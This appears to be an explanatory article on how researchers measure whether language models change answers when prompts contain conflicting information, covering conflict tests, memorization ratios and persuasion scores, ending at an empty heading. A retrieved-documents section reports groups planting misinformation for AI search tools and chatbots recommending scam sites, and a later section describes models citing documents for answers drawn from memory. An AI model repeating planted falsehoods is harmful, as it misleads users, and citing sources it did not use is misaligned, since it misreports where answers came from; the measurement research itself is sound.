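# Measuring how readily language models change their answers when given new information

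## What it means for a model to update on context

The context sensitivity of a large language model is how much its answers change when someone adds information to its prompt, the text the model receives as input. Models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer many factual questions without added information because they learned many facts in training. They can also take answers from a document, a search result or a user's remark in the prompt. Sometimes this information conflicts with what the model learned in training. Since at least 2021, researchers have been measuring which of the two the model follows, how often, and how strongly it favors one over the other.

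### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce a whole response, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

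A language model answers a question by predicting what text is likely to come next, without looking anything up. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the text, it puts a high probability on "Darwin". These words are likely because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and many mentions of Darwin.

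The simplest rule for choosing a token, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one, and the resulting answer is the model's top answer. Experimenters like this rule because the same model gives the same top answer each time it runs on the same prompt. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so developers of chat products usually have the software draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, after adjusting those probabilities with a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. In the textbook's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the top token, "all", from about 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95.

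Under greedy decoding, a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.51 looks identical to one that gives it 0.99. The answer distribution, meaning the probabilities a model gives to all the possible answers to a question, shows the difference. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of an opening after which a model should favour "Berlin", give much less probability to "Bonn" and much less again to "Paris". The distribution also shows that "Bonn" is a less serious error than "Paris", which the top answer alone does not.

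A model's answer distribution is hard to compute because an answer is often longer than one token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If "Charles" has probability 0.80 and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after "Charles", then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.76. The number of possible answers is unlimited, so researchers approximate. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses only the probabilities of the next token, because repeatedly sampling full answers would have taken too much computation. This approximation can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token, such as "New York" and "New Delhi". *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by listing strings that together cover every possible output, none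 of which is the beginning of another, and computing a probability for each.

These measurements require access to a model's prediction probabilities. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared 31 models but had to leave out the leading commercial systems because they don't expose those probabilities. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from smaller, openly published models.

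### What the model learned and what the prompt supplies

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without help from the prompt. It is named after the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, the model predicts the next token across billions of words of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely next time. The weights come to store facts as a by-product. Contextual knowledge is information supplied in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) includes user instructions, retrieved documents and the outputs of software tools in this category.

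In Jurafsky and Martin's account, a prompt changes the text a model works from and the intermediate numbers the network computes. These changes are lost when the conversation ends, because the prompt doesn't alter the model's weights. If a user tells a model on Monday that the office has moved to Leeds, a new conversation on Tuesday starts without that fact unless someone supplies it again. To make the change last, a developer has to alter the weights, either through further training or through a knowledge edit, which deliberately changes one stored fact. Augenstein (2025) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that such edits can disturb other facts as well.

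A model updates on context when adding information to its prompt changes its output, while the network itself stays the same. This does not require the model to believe anything. The old fact also remains in the network, so the model returns to its old answer when asked again without the added information.

### Building a conflict test

If the added information agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, the top answer should not change, and an experimenter who looks only at that answer learns little. Most experiments therefore create a knowledge conflict, where the prompt supports a different answer from the one the model gives without the added information. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a very short example, placing "The capital of France is London" before a factual question.

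1. Ask the question with no added context.
2. Record the prior answer, which is the answer the model gives unaided, along with its probabilities if they are available.
3. Put a statement that supports a different answer in front of the question.
4. Ask again and compare.

An early and much-copied version comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia models, small by later standards, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which made 62,992 prompts. For each prompt, they let the model write a sentence and checked whether it contained the true capital (Warsaw) or the one stated in the prompt (London).

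Skipping the first step, asking the question without added context, can distort the result even when the facts are this familiar. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the same kind of test on who wrote various books. When the prompt named a false author, the smaller models almost never gave the true one. This doesn't show a strong tendency to follow the prompt, because GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters also named the right author 0% of the time without the false statement. They had no correct answer for it to override. On capitals, models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% unaided, so a false statement about a capital usually conflicts with the answer those models would otherwise give.

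Researchers differ over which of a model's prior answers to include. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, discarded cases where a model said it did not know but kept wrong answers, reasoning that these are stored in the weights too. In their example, they ask a model who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is. The model answers Demis Hassabis and writes a supporting passage. They then replace Hassabis with Jeff Dean, have ChatGPT invent a passage supporting Dean, and use a second program to confirm that each passage supports its answer.

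Xie and colleagues also tested whether each model's prior answer was firm by showing the model its own supporting passage as evidence and asking the question again. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model. The researchers dropped those items. This seems sensible, because if an answer changes even when the evidence supports it, the experimenter can learn little from a later change under contrary evidence.

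A further worry is that any text at all, put in front of a question, may disturb the answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) deals with this by running each question with several different openings. For Germany's capital they are:

- nothing at all
- the correct answer
- a related fact (the capital of France is Paris)
- a false claim (Munich)
- a short irrelevant sentence about computers
- an irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens
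- a single stray word, "Calculator"

If "Calculator" moves the probabilities as much as Munich does, the content of the false claim is not what moved them.

Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues used two methods: they let the model greedily generate up to ten tokens and searched the text for either city, and they compared the probabilities of the two cities directly. Across models, the correlation between the two methods was about 0.98 for how often the model chose the memorized city, but only about 0.73 for how often it chose the city in the prompt. The second correlation was lower mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, neither Warsaw nor London, which the probability comparison does not count.

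### Two contexts for one question

An invented example shows why third answers matter. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Poland, first with no context and then with each of two contexts. Context A is the sentence "The capital of Poland is London". Context B is a different text that also promotes London, and its exact wording does not matter. For simplicity, each city name is a single token.

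| Answer | No context | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Kraków | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Other answers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With Context A, the top answer is still Warsaw, so an experimenter who relies on greedy decoding would record no change. But the probability of London rises from 0.01 to 0.40, which means that two in five users of a chat product that samples at temperature 1 would read that Poland's capital is London. With Context B, the top answer changes to Kraków, but the probability of London, the city that Context B was supposed to promote, stays the same.

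Researchers could disagree about which context had more effect without any of them making an arithmetic error, because they might measure the effect differently. One might count changed answers, another might add up all the movement in a column, and a third might look only at the row for London.

It helps to keep three questions separate. The first is whether the answer changed, which the model's written output is enough to settle. The second is how far the probabilities moved, which requires the answer distribution. This movement has a direction as well as a size, since the probability of Warsaw can fall without the probability of London rising. The third is whether the change was right. Answering that requires knowledge of the world and of what the user wanted, which comparing the model's outputs can't provide.

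Even when a prompt makes a plainly false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, it can be unclear whether a model should accept it. Yu and colleagues call this task ambiguous because the prompt can be read as a mistake to ignore or as a premise to adopt. Nguyen and colleagues use an example that begins "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog", and a model that still answers German has not followed the instruction. They also point out that a summary of a news article should stick to the article, while a critique may need outside knowledge.

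Sometimes the context is correct and the model's original answer is wrong. One of the wrong answers that Xie and colleagues kept named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*; the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Fouilhé and colleagues give a more recent example. Spain beat Argentina, the reigning world champions, in the 2026 football final, so a model whose training data stop before that match needs a sentence in its prompt to name the champions correctly. That sentence has the same form as "The capital of Poland is London". A model that accepts both sentences or neither will get one of the two facts wrong, so a high sensitivity score is not good in itself. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that relying more heavily on context can help on some tasks and do harm on others.

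### Retrieved documents

How readily a model updates on context matters in practice because developers now routinely connect models to search engines and document stores. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. Augenstein says this is meant to make up for parametric knowledge that is incomplete or out of date. It works only if a good document can change the model's answer, but a model that changes its answers readily can also be misled by a bad document.

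Bad documents do get into models' context. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, an AdNews report from August 2026, describes online groups that plant misinformation for AI systems to pick up; DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four of the tools cited it within a week, though the tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers planted. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot dog eater.

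These cases differ from the Poland test, where a model has a firm prior answer about Warsaw. A model can have no prior answer about a concept invented last week and probably has none about one journalist's appetite, and a reported death could always have happened after training ended. Parametric knowledge therefore offers little protection against falsehoods of this kind, but a model that dismissed all such reports would also miss the true ones.

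Landymore also reports figures from the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy the products of about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. These rates measure the search engine and the model together, so they can't separate the quality of the pages found from how readily the model repeats them. A conflict test can separate the two because the experimenter chooses the exact text that goes into the prompt.

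## Counting changed answers

The simplest way to measure context sensitivity is to run a conflict test on many questions and count how often the written answer changes. Each response repeats the model's prior answer, matches the context's answer, or does neither, which includes both giving a different answer and refusing to answer. Researchers turn these counts into two statistics, which can give different impressions of the same results.

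The context-following rate is the share of conflict items on which the model gives the context's answer. The memorization ratio leaves out the answers that match neither source:

memorization ratio = prior answers kept / (prior answers kept + context answers adopted)

Suppose that on 100 conflict items a model keeps its prior answer 40 times, adopts the context's answer 50 times and does neither 10 times. The context-following rate is 50/100, or 50%, and the memorization ratio is 40/90, or 44%. Both figures depend on how the researcher treats the other ten answers.

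| Treatment of the ten other answers | Memorization ratio | Context-following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Third category | 40/90 = 44% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Counted as resistance | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Counted as following | 40/100 = 40% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Dropped from the data | 40/90 = 44% | 50/90 = 56% |

Counting the ten as resistance raises the ratio by about six points but doesn't change the rate of following, which already includes all 100 items in its denominator. One reason to count them this way is that a model that writes "I'm not sure" hasn't accepted the false statement, though it hasn't kept its old answer either.

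The ratio also excludes answers that are neither kept nor adopted. A model that kept 4 answers, adopted 5 and wrote something else 91 times would have the same ratio of 44%, but a following rate of only 5%. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report the number of other answers.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had five models answer a question and then told them that a new source disagreed. DeepSeek V3 switched to the new source's answer 53.4% of the time and gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, which leaves about 21% for its original answer. Its memorization ratio is about 28% if the "neither" answers are excluded and 47% if they count as resistance. For the other four models, only 0.7% to 5.9% of answers were "neither", so how they are counted hardly affects the ratio.

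### The 2021 experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) defined the memorization ratio in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, an early and influential study of knowledge conflicts. They started with questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Software found the answers that were people, dates, numbers, organizations or locations, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with something else. One question was "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", with a passage that named Saint Peter. The researchers made four kinds of replacement:

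- another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant (corpus substitution)
- an answer of the wrong type, such as the United Nations (type swap)
- a person, place or organization of a chosen popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views
- another name for the same answer, such as Simon Peter, which creates no real conflict

Automatic replacement is easy, but the rest of the passage still describes the original answer. When the researchers graded samples by hand, they judged 84% of the corpus substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. Xie and colleagues' ChatGPT-written passages avoid this problem.

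Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, which writes its answer word by word. They trained it to answer questions from passages, using either Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, or NewsQA, which is about news articles. They also tested RoBERTa, which can only copy a stretch of text from the passage. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage and asked them again with the altered one.

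The T5 model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on altered versions of its own training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The model trained on NewsQA went back to the original answer up to 75% of the time.

Larger models kept more of their original answers. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest T5 model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). RoBERTa's ratio was close to zero, as expected for a model that has to copy from the passage. But at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the change.

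These figures depended heavily on how the models were trained. Adding altered passages to T5's training data cut the ratio on its training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on another dataset, TriviaQA, for a model trained with several passages per question instead of one. The 2021 percentages describe small models trained for a single task, and they are a poor guide to how a chatbot from 2026 treats a document.

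### Why researchers still count

Counting has outlasted those models because it needs only the text of the answer, so it can be used to test commercial models whose developers don't expose prediction probabilities. Jeripity Venkata put a single contradicting sentence before each of 450 questions and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in that sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The main experiments took 8,970 requests to five models and cost about $95.

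A count based on finished answers also reflects what users see. Probability measures often use only the first token of an answer, and *DYNAMICQA* (2024) cites evidence that this token can be a poor guide to the whole response.

Because each item has a definite outcome, researchers can also track individual items across conditions. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) changed the instructions around a set of false passages and compared the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini model item by item. The model switched to the false answer on 976 of 1,825 questions and away from it on six, a difference that is very unlikely to be noise.

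### Shifts below the top answer

Counting changed answers under greedy decoding misses any shift that leaves the top answer unchanged, such as London's rise to 0.40 under Context A in the previous section's example. It can also exaggerate a small shift. If Warsaw fell from 0.51 to 0.49 while London rose from 0.49 to 0.51, this would count as a complete change of answer.

Nguyen and colleagues observed such hidden shifts when they gave a Qwen2.5 model false statements about official languages. Some statements made the false answer much more probable without making it the top answer. Similar shifts may also have occurred in the 2021 data. Longpre and colleagues found that when T5 kept its original answer despite an altered passage, it was less confident than before in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the question set. If the passages had made no difference, the figure should have been near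 50%.

A researcher who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times at temperature 1 and counting the answers. With Context A, 100 runs should produce London about 40 times. The margin of error on that estimate is about ten percentage points either way, and the method takes 100 requests instead of one. This seems well worth doing for a few important questions, but for thousands of questions it is usually easier to use an open model and read the probabilities directly.

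### Facts the model never knew

A model can have a low memorization ratio because it readily follows the context or because it had no correct answer to keep, like the small models in the previous section that could not say who wrote particular books. Du and colleagues raise the same problem for a version of the ratio that they calculate for each question across many contexts. When a question's ratio was below 0.2, they could not tell whether the model had learned the fact but readily changed its answer, or had never learned it.

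This objection applies to the 2021 experiments. Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, so it could have read the answer there instead of remembering it. This may partly explain why the ratio was only 1.5% on questions whose answers were absent from the training set. It may also explain some of the effect of model size, since larger models generally recall more facts without a passage.

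Researchers can fix this with a closed-book check, asking each question without any context and reporting the known and unknown items separately. Lai and Huang did this with questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024. They paired each question with a false news-style passage and told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge.

| Model | Questions known without context | False answers adopted, known questions | False answers adopted, unknown questions | False answers adopted, all questions |
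|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 of 1,825 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 of 1,825 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |

Over all questions, DeepSeek-V3 adopted false answers 37 points more often than GPT-5.1. On the questions each model could already answer correctly, the gap was 30 points. So some of the overall gap exists because DeepSeek-V3 could answer fewer of the questions, but most of it has another cause.

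Asking a model the question is a better way to find out whether it can already answer than checking the event's date. All of these events happened before DeepSeek-V3's reported training cutoff, but it answered only 41% of the questions correctly. On a second set of questions, meant to cover events after the models' cutoffs, o4-mini answered 10% correctly with no passage. Some of those questions turned out to be about older facts, such as which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

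A single closed-book answer can still be a lucky guess. Repeating the question in different words would catch some of these guesses but require more queries. Xie and colleagues address a similar concern by testing whether a model keeps its answer when shown evidence that supports it.

### Aliases, hedges and double answers

A person or a program has to sort each answer into a group. The simplest method is to compare strings of characters, but this makes predictable mistakes. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so "the astros" did not count as "the Houston Astros". They examined 40 of the "other" answers from their corpus substitutions by hand and found that 20% were the original or substitute answer in different words. With alias substitutions, 40% of the "other" answers were really the original.

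Looser matching produces different errors. Jeripity Venkata searched each response for names of at least six characters and acknowledges that this can miss short surnames. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a case where their software matched "1982" inside "1982-83". Lists of accepted aliases and better handling of numbers and dates can fix many of these errors.

Answers that include both the passage's claim and the model's own are harder to classify. Abbas and colleagues changed facts in retrieved passages and found that in 25.7% of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value, then the true one, and objected that the passage seemed wrong. The other five models, all smaller, did this in no more than 1% of records. The researchers' matching program couldn't classify answers that contained both values, so they at first discarded them. Keeping that rule would have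 removed a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's data, including what were arguably its best answers.

Answers that follow the passage while objecting to it can be hard to classify. Abbas and colleagues counted them as following the passage. Three human annotators then judged 120 of the model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. The majority disagreed with the label on 20, and 15 of those were answers of this kind, which the annotators judged to be from memory. A separate category for answers that report a conflict would avoid forcing a choice between the two.

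Many researchers now use a second language model to sort the answers. In Lai and Huang's study, Gemini 3 Flash labelled each response as the correct answer, the planted false answer, an abstention or another error. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 200, but with only 80% of the "other error" labels. No human checked the labels, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The categories compare each answer with the truth rather than with the model's prior answer. If a model starts with a wrong answer and sticks to it, the response counts as another error, so researchers can't calculate a memorization ratio from these labels alone for facts the model got wrong.

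### Answers that agree with the document

An answer that matches a document does not show that the model used the document if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a possibility called post-rationalization, in which the model answers from parametric knowledge and then finds a document to cite. Even if the document supports the answer, the citation can mislead the reader about where the answer came from.

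When a model's answer agrees with the retrieved passages, one way to test whether it came from them or from memory is to change the passages. Abbas and colleagues took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and that it had relied on memory if it repeated the original. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four Qwen2.5 and Llama models with at least 3 billion parameters, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

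The details of the swap greatly affect the results. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 while the title still showed the true year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years.

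A closed-book check can't replace the swap. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage on 191 of those 220. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models usually rely on the context when they could answer from either context or memory, since its classifiers attributed 87.1% of such answers to the context.

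The swap can also misidentify the source of a claim, because the altered passage differs from the one the user's model read. A model may rely on a passage that fits what it learned in training but answer from memory once an edit makes the passage implausible. Abbas and colleagues would then label the claim as coming from memory, even though the original passage had produced it.

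## Measuring change across all possible answers

In 2024, Du and colleagues introduced two scores that use a model's whole answer distribution, so they capture shifts that leave the top answer unchanged. The persuasion score measures how much one context changes the distribution. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts for one question about one entity, such as a person, a place or a book. Researchers can use persuasion scores to compare contexts and susceptibility scores to compare questions.

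### The persuasion score

The persuasion score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The simplest version compares the distribution with the context to the distribution without it:

1. For each possible answer, divide its probability with the context by its probability without the context.
2. Take the natural logarithm (ln) of that ratio, which is positive if the answer became more likely and negative if it became less likely.
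3. Multiply the result by the answer's probability with the context, so that the answers the model is now likely to give count most.
4. Add up the results for all the answers.

For the invented Poland example, where both contexts promote London, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) = −0.271 | 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.90) = −0.320 |
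| Kraków | 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.06) = −0.022 | 0.71 × ln(0.71/0.06) = 1.754 |
| London | 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.01) = 1.476 | 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) = 0 |
| Other answers | 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.03) = 0 | 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.03) = 0 |
| Total | 1.183 | 1.434 |

The totals are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72, so 1.18 nats corresponds to a factor of about 3.3. Roughly, an answer the model gives after reading Context A is on average 3.3 times as probable as it was before. For Context B, the factor is about 4.2.

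A score of zero means the context changed none of the probabilities, and the score is never negative. It has no fixed maximum, because a rise from a very small probability adds a lot to it. If London had started at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and still reached 0.40, its row would contribute 3.32 nats instead of 1.48.

KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping the two for Context A gives 0.47 nats instead of 1.18. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) avoids both problems by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It gives the same result in either order and is always finite. On this measure, Context A scores 0.15 nats and Context B scores 0.26.

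Context B scores higher on both measures, although it did not make London more likely. Neither measure accounts for which answer gained probability, so a context can score highly by raising the probability of an answer that nobody intended. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about Austria's official language. The model starts with equal probabilities for German, English, French and Tagalog. One context raises the probability of German to 1, and another does the same for English. Both contexts score ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even if both were meant to promote German. Nguyen and colleagues' own measure, the targeted persuasion score, requires the researcher to name the intended answer.

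### The susceptibility score

The susceptibility score is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much knowing which context came before the question reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty. The entropy of a distribution is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely, reaching 0.69 nats for two answers and 1.39 for four.

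Suppose a coin flip decides whether the model sees Context A or Context B. Averaging the two distributions gives Warsaw 0.40, Kraków 0.365, London 0.205 and other answers 0.03. The entropy of this average is 1.16 nats, which measures the uncertainty about the model's answer before we know which context it saw. Once we know the context, the entropy is 0.88 nats for Context A or 0.74 for Context B, an average of 0.81. The susceptibility score is the amount of uncertainty that knowing the context removes on average, about 0.35 nats.

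The score is zero if the answer distribution is the same whichever context the model is given. It can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution, and it reaches that limit only when each context fully determines the answer.

### Two possible starting points

The two persuasion scores calculated earlier average 1.31 nats, far more than the mutual information of 0.35 nats. They differ because mutual information compares each context with the average over all contexts, whereas the persuasion scores compare each context with no context.

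| | Compared with no context | Compared with the average over contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| Context B | 1.43 | 0.32 |
| Average of the two | 1.31 | 0.35 |

The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does here. Du and colleagues describe their scores in words as a comparison with the question alone, but their formula compares with the average over contexts instead. In their experiments, they weighted every sampled context equally in that average, according to their appendix.

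Nguyen and colleagues interpret the score differently, as a comparison of the answer distribution before and after the context. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, also use the question alone as the baseline in their faster approximation. An earlier measure, in Megagon Labs' *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise compares a model's predictions before and after it receives a fact. Anyone reporting a persuasion score should therefore state which comparison they used.

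The two versions measure different things. If every context made the model say London with complete certainty, the susceptibility score would be zero, because knowing the context would not help predict the answer, even though the model would have changed its answer from Warsaw every time. A developer who wants to know how adding a document changes an answer should compare the model's answer with the document to its answer with no context.

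The average has an advantage too. Comparing a context with many others removes the effect that any added text would have had.

### The experiment

Du and colleagues took 122 relations from YAGO, a public database of facts. A relation is a type of fact, such as a country's capital or the university a person attended. For each relation they drew 50 real entities from the database, such as the singer Adele, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same kind, such as a person named Udo König.

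They then filled in templates to make 600 one-sentence contexts for each relation. Each entity appeared in six of them:

- two plain statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London"
- two assertive statements, which added "definitely"
- two negations, which said that the capital is not a given city

The researchers asked about each entity in four ways. Two were open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and two were closed, such as "Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?" The original answer to the closed questions was always yes. This made 48,800 questions, and testing each one after 600 contexts took about 29 million runs per model. The researchers tested six Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. These models were not trained as chat assistants, so the results are a weak guide to how a current chatbot behaves.

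To check that the persuasion score measures what it should, the researchers tested whether contexts scored higher when the 6.9-billion-parameter model adopted the answer they contained than when it did not. The difference was statistically significant for 59% of open questions but only 34% of closed ones.

The results for open questions offer moderate support. A perfect match was unlikely because the score also rises when a context pushes the model to a third answer, as Context B does. The results for closed questions are poor, which Du and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that single words may be responsible. For example, "definitely" may make "Yes" more likely whatever the rest of the sentence says. The score is also positive when a context only makes the model more certain of a "Yes" it was already going to give.

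The scores at least varied very little when the researchers drew three different random samples of contexts or reworded a closed question. They varied more between the two open wordings, the question "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Slovenia is", which can continue in many ways that don't name a city.

Du and colleagues also compared susceptibility with a memorization ratio calculated separately for each question. The highest susceptibility scores fell as the ratio rose, which makes sense because a model that keeps its answer has usually not changed its probabilities much. For closed questions, however, typical susceptibility mostly rose with the ratio, perhaps because the contexts were again strengthening a "Yes".

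### Which contexts had the most effect

Contexts that named the entity in the question scored significantly higher than those that didn't for 95% to 100% of open questions and 83% to 100% of closed ones, depending on the model. The gap grew with model size.

The design somewhat favors this result. Only six of the 600 contexts name any given entity, so the average used as the starting point comes almost entirely from contexts about other entities. A context about another country can change the model's answer about Poland and still score close to zero if most of the other contexts change it in the same way.

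Adding "definitely" raised the persuasion score for most closed questions but few open ones. The effect was strongest in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at using context and that larger ones have firmer prior knowledge. The models were probably not treating a confident statement as better evidence, since the effect largely disappeared when they had to name something instead of answering yes or no.

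Negation made a significant difference for 88% of closed questions and 74% of open ones in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with negated statements scoring higher than plain ones for some questions and lower for others. The score can't show whether the model interpreted "not" correctly. If the context stated that Slovenia's capital is not Vienna and the model then answered "Vienna", that context could score as highly as one stating that Vienna is the capital.

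### Familiar entities and confident answers

Du and colleagues expected new information to change models' answers less when the question was about an entity that appeared often in the training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were closed. The difference generally grew with model size. The smallest model showed no difference, possibly because it had learned too little about the real entities.

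The researchers also searched about a third of the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its correct answer and compared these counts with the susceptibility scores. The rank correlation was −0.23, where −1 would mean that susceptibility always fell as the count rose and 0 would mean no relationship. This correlation is too weak for the count to predict the score of any one fact well.

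The highest scores again showed the clearer pattern. Some rare pairs of entity and answer had high susceptibility and others had low, while very common pairs rarely had high susceptibility. Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the counts with the number of links an entity has in YAGO for the relevant relation. Later studies found more mixed effects of familiarity.

A model that starts out confident in its answer can be less susceptible, because the same proportional change in odds moves less probability when the alternative starts out very unlikely. Suppose London and Warsaw are the only two possible answers, and a context multiplies the odds of London against Warsaw by 20.

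| London without context | London with context | Persuasion score, compared with no context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.63 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 nats |

If a model answers Warsaw with near certainty after almost every context, its average distribution has very little entropy, so the limit on mutual information also implies a low susceptibility score. An unfamiliar entity allows a high score but doesn't guarantee one, because a model can be equally unsure after every context.

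A context can score high even when the model starts out confident in a different answer, as long as it overcomes that confidence. A context that makes London certain scores 0.92 nats if London's probability started at 0.40, and 6.9 nats if it started at 0.001. The low scores for familiar entities are therefore a finding about how these models responded to these sentences, and do not follow from the formula alone.

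### Two applications

Du and colleagues measured susceptibility scores for pairs of famous friends, such as Harry Potter and Ron Weasley, and famous enemies, such as David and Goliath. They asked the 6.9-billion-parameter model about each pair's relationship after giving it sentences stating that one loves or hates the other. The enemies had lower susceptibility scores. Social scientists who use models to label relationships in text might therefore find that the text influences the labels for friends more. But the researchers chose the pairs by hand, and the enemy pairs include Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The difference could come from how well known the pairs are, or from how odd the sentences sound.

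In the second application, on gender stereotypes, the researchers put statements such as "Men are not good at multitasking" before unfinished sentences about people with typically male or female names. Susceptibility scores for male names were highest when the statements applied stereotypes about women to men, and lowest when they used the usual stereotypes about men. Du and colleagues take this to hint that the training data contain more stereotypes about men than about women. This reading is speculative, since the score doesn't measure whether the model's sentences became more or less stereotyped.

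### How the choice of contexts affects the scores

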